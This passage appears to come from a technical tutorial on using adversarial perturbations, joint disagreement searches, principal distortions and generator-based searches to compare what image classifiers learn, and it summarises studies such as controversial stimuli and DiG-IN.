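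One check is to give the robust model's perturbation to the original model. If the original also outputs the target label, it responds to something in the perturbation. It may still rely mainly on other features for ordinary images, so the comparison should also include both models' labels on test sets that separate the suspected features. For the bottles, such a test set would show whether the robust model still labels photographs by which phone took them.

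SmoothGrad gives a clearer picture without changing the original model's weights. It averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the image, so the result describes the model's average response near the image, including its response to noisy images unlike those it trained on.

### Do robust models converge?

If adversarial training removes fragile features, models with different designs may be left with much the same robust ones. Testing this idea requires comparing which features the models use. Comparing their representations of ordinary photographs can be misleading, because features occur together. For example, one network might recognise dogs by their ears and another by their fur, but they would represent photographs of dogs similarly because most dogs have both features.

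Image inversion separates such features. It begins with a seed image $s$ from a different class than the target image $x$, for example a bird when the target is a dog. Gradient descent then changes the seed to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert R_A(s) - R_A(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert R_A(x)\rVert_2}$$

where $R_A$ is model A's representation. If A recognises dogs by their ears, the search has a reason to add ears to the bird but no reason to add fur. A second model that relies on fur will then represent the inverted image quite differently. The change from the seed to the inverted image is itself a targeted perturbation, with a representation as its target.

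Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used inversion to compare architectures. They found that standard networks were much less alike than ordinary comparisons had suggested, but that similarity between architectures increased as the networks became more robust. They concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations regardless of architecture.

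Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this claim on more datasets and with more measures. They used up to seven convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, or CIFAR-10. The L2 training budgets ranged from 0 to 3 for the two ImageNet datasets and from 0 to 1 for CIFAR-10. They used CKA, as Jones and colleagues did, and three other measures, one of which checks whether an image has the same ten nearest neighbours in both representations.

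| Comparison as robustness increases | Full ImageNet | 100-class ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations of inverted images | More similar | More similar | More similar |
| Representations of ordinary images | More similar | No consistent trend | No consistent trend |

On the two smaller datasets, only the nearest-neighbour measure showed a significant trend for ordinary images. More robust models agreed on the label less often, on average, for ordinary images, but more often for inverted images.

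Some of the fall in agreement is expected, because robust models make more mistakes and can make different ones. For example, the standard ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-50-4 have ImageNet accuracies of 69.8 and 77.9 per cent, which limits their agreement to between 48 and 92 per cent of images. At a training budget of 3, the accuracies are 53.1 and 69.7 per cent, and the possible range is 23 to 83 per cent. Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement stayed well below its upper limit, so accuracy differences did not force it down. Agreement rose relative to the possible range, but they give this little weight because the lower limit assumes an unlikely arrangement of mistakes.

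Uneven training may also have obscured the trends. Training with a larger budget normally lowers accuracy, but on ImageNet, DenseNet-161 scored 60.1 per cent with a budget of 1 and 66.1 per cent with a budget of 3. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the standard networks ranged from 81.5 to 94.2 per cent. Training runs of more even quality would give a better test of whether the datasets differ.

To find out why similar representations led to different predictions, Klabunde and colleagues removed the last layer of each ImageNet model trained with a budget of 3 and trained a new linear layer on the model's representation. The new classifiers were less accurate, but except in pairs involving ResNet-18, they agreed with one another more than the original standard or robust classifiers had. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from the last layer.

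The last layer also affects targeted perturbations. Close to the original image, the most effective L2 perturbation follows the difference between the output weights of the original and target labels, backpropagated to the pixels, as in the small linear networks of Stevinson and colleagues. Two models with identical representations but different last layers can therefore have different perturbations for the same target label. Attacks on the representation don't depend on the last layer, so using them alongside attacks on the label would show whether two robust models differ in the features they compute or in how they combine them.

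### Robust models as sources of transferable perturbations

If robust models share features, their perturbations should transfer well between them. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 convolutional and transformer architectures and compared them with standard versions. Their transfer test used four small architectures as sources and eight mostly larger ones as destinations, with standard and adversarially trained versions of each. They made untargeted perturbations of 2,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table gives the destinations' average accuracy, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

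| Source | Adversarially trained destinations | Standard destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Perturbations from adversarially trained source models were more effective against both standard and adversarially trained destination models, and most effective against the latter. Average accuracy was 9.0 per cent between two adversarially trained convolutional networks and 12.0 per cent between two adversarially trained transformers. Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to meaningful features that the models share. In their example, an adversarially trained DenseNet responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while a standard one responded more to feathers and patches of background.

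The transferred perturbations had a budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in training. Direct PGD attacks with a budget of only 5/255 lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained convolutional networks to between 5 and 13 per cent. The transferred perturbations thus needed to be about three times as large to have a similar effect, which suggests that much of each model's sensitivity was not shared. The perturbations were also untargeted, so the results do not show that two models associate the same pattern with the same label.

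At first sight, the source models of Awad and colleagues might seem too robust for their targeted perturbations to transfer well. In earlier experiments by Springer and colleagues, targeted transfer to standard networks peaked when the source was trained with an L2 budget between about 0.1 and 1, and it was well below that peak at budgets of 3 to 5. Awad and colleagues trained their sources with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, which allows an L2 change of up to 3.0 in a 224 by 224 colour image.

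The two scales are not equivalent, however. A perturbation within that budget reaches an L2 length of 3.0 only if every pixel value changes by the full two levels. An L2 budget of 3 also allows much larger changes concentrated in a few pixels, and Awad and colleagues did not train their networks on such changes. One study also measured untargeted transfer, while the other measured targeted transfer. Awad and colleagues trained at only one level of robustness, so their results can show that this level was better than none, but not where transfer peaks.

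The two studies agree about adversarially trained destinations. Springer and colleagues found that targeted transfer to destinations with a training budget of 3 increased with the robustness of the source. The best source therefore depends on whether the destination is standard or robust.

### Choosing how robust the models should be

Researchers who want to learn about a particular model, such as one already in use, should attack that model as it is. An adversarially trained copy may help them choose which visible features to test, but they need to test any conclusion about the original model on that model.

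Slightly robust models are better for comparing what networks learn from two training sets or recipes. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 training budget of about 0.1 is a reasonable start if the perturbations will also be tried on standard convolutional networks, and 0.5 to 1 is better for transformers. Accuracy drops only slightly at small budgets. In the models that Klabunde and colleagues tested, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8 per cent with standard training to 74.1 per cent at a budget of 0.25 and 70.4 per cent at a budget of 1. Larger images need a larger L2 budget for the same change per pixel value, so 0.1 would become about 0.46 for the bottle photographs.

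Strongly robust models, trained with L2 budgets of about 3, are useful for studying large, visible features or models that will be deployed with adversarial training. At that budget, ResNet-50's accuracy was 62.8 per cent. These models are a poor choice for finding faint shortcuts. Robust training may also create similarities between them, which could explain the greater overlap among adversarially trained networks in the brain-prediction study.

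The models being compared need the same training norm, budget and number of attack steps. Otherwise, a difference caused by robustness can be mistaken for one caused by data or architecture. If computing time allows, training models with each recipe at budgets of 0, 0.1, 1 and 3 shows how the perturbations change with robustness. A pattern that separates two recipes at 0 and 0.1 but disappears at 1 may come from a fragile feature. Removing the pattern and retraining the standard model would test this.

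## Searching directly for images on which two models disagree

A perturbation computed on one model shows where that model is most sensitive, which may not be where it differs from another model. Suppose two four-pixel classifiers, A and B, both start at a target margin of −1.2, and their weight differences between the target and the other label are $u_A = (8, 2, 0, 0)$ and $u_B = (8, 0, 2, 0)$. The first pixel accounts for 94 per cent of the squared change in each model's shortest perturbation, and the cosine between the two perturbations is 0.94. A researcher would probably call these models alike, although only A uses the second pixel and only B uses the third.

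The remedy is to search for a single perturbation that changes A's output but not B's. The shortest one that brings A to a tie is $(0.07, 0.31, -0.29, 0)$. It mainly brightens the second pixel and darkens the third. Darkening the third lowers B's margin, so the first can be brightened slightly without changing B's output. The perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.43, three times that of A's own perturbation, because it can only slightly change the pixel that most affects A's output.

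### One objective for two models

Let $q$ be the probabilities that B gives for the original image, and $p^A$ and $p^B$ the two models' probabilities for the altered image. The search then solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \log p^A_t(x+\delta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p^B_k(x+\delta)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if B's probabilities stay the same and grows as they move away. The gradient of the whole objective is

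$$J_A^\top (e_t - p^A) \;-\; \lambda\, J_B^\top (p^B - q)$$

The part of the gradient for A is the same as in an ordinary targeted attack. The part for B is zero at the original image, so a search that starts there at first attacks only A. B affects the steps only after its output has changed. PGD works as before, with one backward pass through each model per step.

If the weight $\lambda$ is too small, the search returns an ordinary perturbation that may change both models' outputs. If it is too large, the steps mostly undo small changes in B's output, and A never reaches the target. A practical rule is to raise $\lambda$ until B's output stays within a stated tolerance, such as no probability changing by more than 0.01.

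That tolerance can be misleading if B is very confident. With two labels, B's margin can fall from 9.2 to 4.6 while its probability for the correct label drops only from 0.9999 to 0.99. The perturbation may then contain patterns that B does respond to. Penalising changes in the differences between B's logits avoids this.

Another option is to remove from A's gradient the part that lies along B's:

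$$g_A - \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert_2^2}\, g_B$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two target margins. This needs no weight and gives the perturbation in the example exactly. In a deep network, B's gradient changes from step to step and small errors build up, so a penalty is still useful for correcting them.

### Digits that two networks label differently

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) made images that push two models towards different labels, rather than holding one model fixed. People can agree with at most one of the two labels, so each image is evidence against at least one of the models. Ordinary test images rarely provide such evidence, because accurate models mostly agree on them. In one of their hypothetical examples, which resembles the bottle study, a network could tell pets from wild animals by the camera used, because owners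 photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

To make model A output 7 and model B output 3, they used the score

$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

They let each model detect several digits or none, so the probabilities did not have to add up to one. For the search itself, they replaced the minimum with a smooth version. If $l_1, \dots, l_4$ are the logits for the four conditions, with the sign reversed where a digit should be absent, they maximised $-\log\sum_i e^{-\alpha l_i}$. Its gradient is

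$$\alpha\sum_i w_i \nabla l_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\alpha l_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha l_j}}$$

The condition furthest from being met has the largest weight, so the balance between the models adjusts itself during the search.

Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digits. They started from random noise, set no limit on how much the image could change, and tried all 90 ordered pairs of digits for each of the 36 pairs of models. Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of the resulting images and 100 ordinary ones. The best predictor of the ratings was a model that learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a new image by how probable it is under each digit. A second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 models and two groups of 30 people, with each group rating its own set of 420 synthesised images. The best predictor in this experiment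 was a model that had learned both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are, followed by two adversarially trained networks. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

The ranking depended on the kind of image. On ordinary digits alone, the winner of the first experiment predicted the ratings less well than networks trained only to classify. Both rankings are based on one trained copy of each model.

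When both models in a pair were standard classifiers, people could not recognise anything in the images. Such images are evidence against both models as accounts of human vision, but they don't show what either network responds to. An exhaustive search would also have to cover 999,000 ordered pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for each pair of models, so Golan and colleagues suggest testing only a sample.

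They also considered Bayesian optimal experimental design, which chooses the images whose human labels would most reduce the uncertainty about which model is right. They found this hard to do for deep networks without strong assumptions. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review that connects this approach with controversial images.

### Small changes that separate a set of models

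Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, stay close to a photograph and can compare many models at once. They start with each model's Jacobian $J$, whose rows are here the gradients of the activations in a chosen layer. A small change $v$ to the image moves the representation by $Jv$, and the length of that movement is the model's sensitivity to the change:

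$$d(v) = \lVert Jv\rVert_2 = \sqrt{v^\top J^\top J\, v}$$

The matrix $J^\top J$ has a row and a column for every pixel value and determines the model's sensitivity to every small change in the image. It is the Fisher information matrix of the representation if each activation has independent Gaussian noise of the same strength. The model is most sensitive to changes along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and least sensitive to changes along the one with the smallest.

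Comparing those eigenvectors can miss a difference between models, just as comparing separate perturbations can. Suppose model A's sensitivities to four single pixels are 10, 4, 2 and 1, and model B's are 10, 2, 4 and 1. For model A, $J^\top J$ is then diagonal, with entries 100, 16, 4 and 1. Both models are most sensitive to the first pixel and least sensitive to the fourth, and they differ only in their sensitivities to the second and third.

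Feather and colleagues instead look for two changes, $v_1$ and $v_2$, that maximise the variance across all the models of

$$L_n = \log\frac{d_n(v_1)}{d_n(v_2)}$$

where $d_n$ is the sensitivity of model $n$. They call these changes the principal distortions. In the example, they are the second and third pixels, with $L = 0.69$ for A and −0.69 for B. Doubling all of a model's sensitivities doesn't alter its $L$, so a model doesn't stand out merely for being less sensitive overall, as adversarially trained models are. For an ImageNet-sized image, $J^\top J$ would have about 23 billion entries, but a program can compute the products it needs without writing the matrix out.

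Feather and colleagues applied the method to several layers of ResNet50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, using 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to the distortion that fell mainly on textured, high-contrast parts of the image, and ResNet50 was more sensitive to the one that fell on smooth areas. The result was the same with three copies of each network trained from different seeds. Adding versions trained on images with replaced textures made little difference, and the distortions still separated the networks by architecture.

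Adding adversarially trained versions instead produced distortions that separated the networks by training method. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour or shading around edges.

A perturbation concentrated in smooth areas may therefore partly reflect the network's architecture. Both networks in the bottle study were ResNet34s, so architecture would not explain why only the Disjoint model's perturbations had bands on blank plastic.

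The sensitivities are exact only for very small changes. They also measure how far a representation moves, not which label the model outputs, so supporting a claim about labels requires running the classifier on images with the distortion added at increasing strengths.

### Keeping the images realistic

A search that can change every pixel freely often finds patterns that no photograph contains. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, restrict the search to images that Stable Diffusion can make. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. Augustin and colleagues use a version of this process with no further randomness, so the starting noise and the encoded prompt fully determine the image $x$. Gradients can then pass from the classifiers back through all the denoising steps, and the program adjusts the noise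 and the prompt's encoding to maximise

$$p_A(y \mid x) - p_B(y \mid x)$$

for a chosen class $y$. The two models have equal weight, but the gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the probability is close to zero or one. It therefore helps to begin with an image that the models already assign to the class. Augustin and colleagues began with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. They ran 15 optimisation steps, each through 25 denoising steps. To discourage adversarial patterns, they averaged the loss over 16 random crops with added noise.

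They first compared an adversarially trained vision transformer with a standard one. The objects in the images kept their shapes, but their surfaces became smooth and cartoon-like. The standard model's confidence fell to zero, while the adversarially trained model's rose. This agrees with tests by Itazuri and colleagues, in which an adversarially trained network relied less on fine texture.

The next comparison was between CLIP, which matches images to class names, and a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet. CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It seems to have matched the images to parts of the class names, which would be hard to infer from a noise-like perturbation.

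### What a generator adds and hides

The main objection to this method is that its results depend on the generator as well as the classifiers. A search through Stable Diffusion can't find a pattern that Stable Diffusion can't produce, even if a classifier relies on it. In the bottle study, the trace of the phone may lie in the fine texture of blank plastic. A generator would probably replace that texture with its own, so the search might find some visible feature on which the Disjoint and Balanced models disagree and miss the phone's trace. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss weaknesses involving things Stable Diffusion hasn't learned. Their images also have its faults, such as badly drawn hands and feet.

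The choice of generator can even change which model performs best in a comparison. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same basic architecture but different training. In the experiments, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. When the pairs were randomly chosen computer-rendered faces seen from the front, no network predicted the judgements significantly better than another. The networks did differ in how well they predicted judgements of pairs optimised to make the networks disagree.

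However, the ranking depended on where the faces came from. A network trained to identify people in photographs did worse than four of the other five networks on randomly chosen rendered faces in varied poses, but better than all five on randomly chosen photorealistic faces from the generator StyleGAN3.

Augustin and colleagues ran several checks that other researchers can copy. Both vision transformers usually gave the right label to the images Stable Diffusion produced before optimisation, so the usual artefacts in its images did not cause the disagreement on their own. CLIP made the same errors when a vision transformer replaced the ConvNeXt, which suggests that the errors come from CLIP itself.

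They also searched a large collection of web images for real pictures of the same kind. They found many stone bridges and wooden tables with spoons that confirmed the errors, but only a few pictures of the words "space bar" against a background of outer space, which CLIP labelled "space bar". On ImageNet's validation photographs, CLIP labelled 14 per cent of viaducts "steel arch bridge".

These checks can expose patterns that the generator added, but not patterns that it left out. Finding those also requires a search over pixels with the same pair of models. If a small pixel change makes the models disagree and the generator can't produce an image that does, the models probably differ on patterns that the generator can't produce.

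### Cost and readability

The table compares the methods for one image or starting point, one target label and ten models. The searches differ greatly in cost.

| Method | Searches | Appearance of the result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbations | 10 | Usually like noise for standard models | Where each model is sensitive |
| Joint search over pixels | 90, one per ordered pair | Usually like noise for standard models | A change that affects one model but not the other |
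| Principal distortions | 1, using all ten models | Noise or colour changes, often in telling places | How the models' sensitivities differ near one image |
| Joint search through a generator | 90, one per ordered pair | Recognisable objects | Visible content on which two models disagree |

An attack like Dhawan's, with 60 steps and about six rounds of bisection, takes about 360 backward passes through one model. A joint search over pixels doubles the work per step and adds the search for $\lambda$. One DiG-IN image takes 375 denoising steps, forwards and backwards, through a large generator. Separate attacks can also require a lot of computation in total, as when McNeal and Ratan Murty ran nearly two million to compare brain-prediction networks. But separate perturbations can be reused, so adding an eleventh model takes one more search per image, compared with 20 more for the joint methods.

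It makes sense to perturb images for each model separately first, then run a joint search if the two models' perturbations look alike or differ in ways that are hard to interpret.

### Disagreements that belong to one trained copy

A joint search looks for any difference between two models, including accidents of training. Reznik and colleagues show how much this can matter. They assigned a different target label to each of two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and maximised

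$$\log p_A(a \mid x) + \log p_B(b \mid x)$$

Neither term can exceed zero, so a high probability in one model can't make up for a very low one in the other. The search used the image generator BigGAN and an evolutionary method that needs only the models' outputs, so it would also work on a classifier available only through an online service that returns probabilities. Each run generated up to 11,000 images, and the main set had 2,688 runs.

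From these they selected 1,008 images on which two of four classifiers disagreed, and 60 people chose between the two target labels. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time, whereas each classifier predicted it 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. Every answer agreed with exactly one model of the pair, so the average across the four had to be about 50 per cent, and the informative result is that no classifier did much better than the others.

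Images made to separate other models show more clearly how well the classifiers matched people in general. On those images, the same four classifiers agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time, and another 17 robust classifiers averaged 67.3 per cent. Two people agreed 81.3 per cent of the time on average. Much of the mismatch with people was therefore specific to the models used in the search. Reznik and colleagues had only one copy of each model, so they could not tell whether this mismatch came from the type of model or from a single training run.

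Nakkiran's attack, an extreme case of a joint search, found images on which one network disagreed with ten copies trained in the same way. An image on which two models disagree is therefore no evidence that their training recipes led to different features.

To compare recipes, the search should include several seeds of each. With $m$ copies of both, the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p^{A_i}_t(x+\delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{B_i}(x+\delta)$$

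where $D_{B_i}$ is the divergence of copy $B_i$ from its original output. The perturbation then needs testing on new copies that the search did not use. For the bottles, the search would raise "manufacturer 1" in several Disjoint models while holding several Balanced models fixed. If the result also changed the label in new Disjoint models and left new Balanced models unaffected, the difference would come from the training sets and not from one training run. Running the same search between two groups of Balanced models would show how large a perturbation is needed when the recipes are identical.
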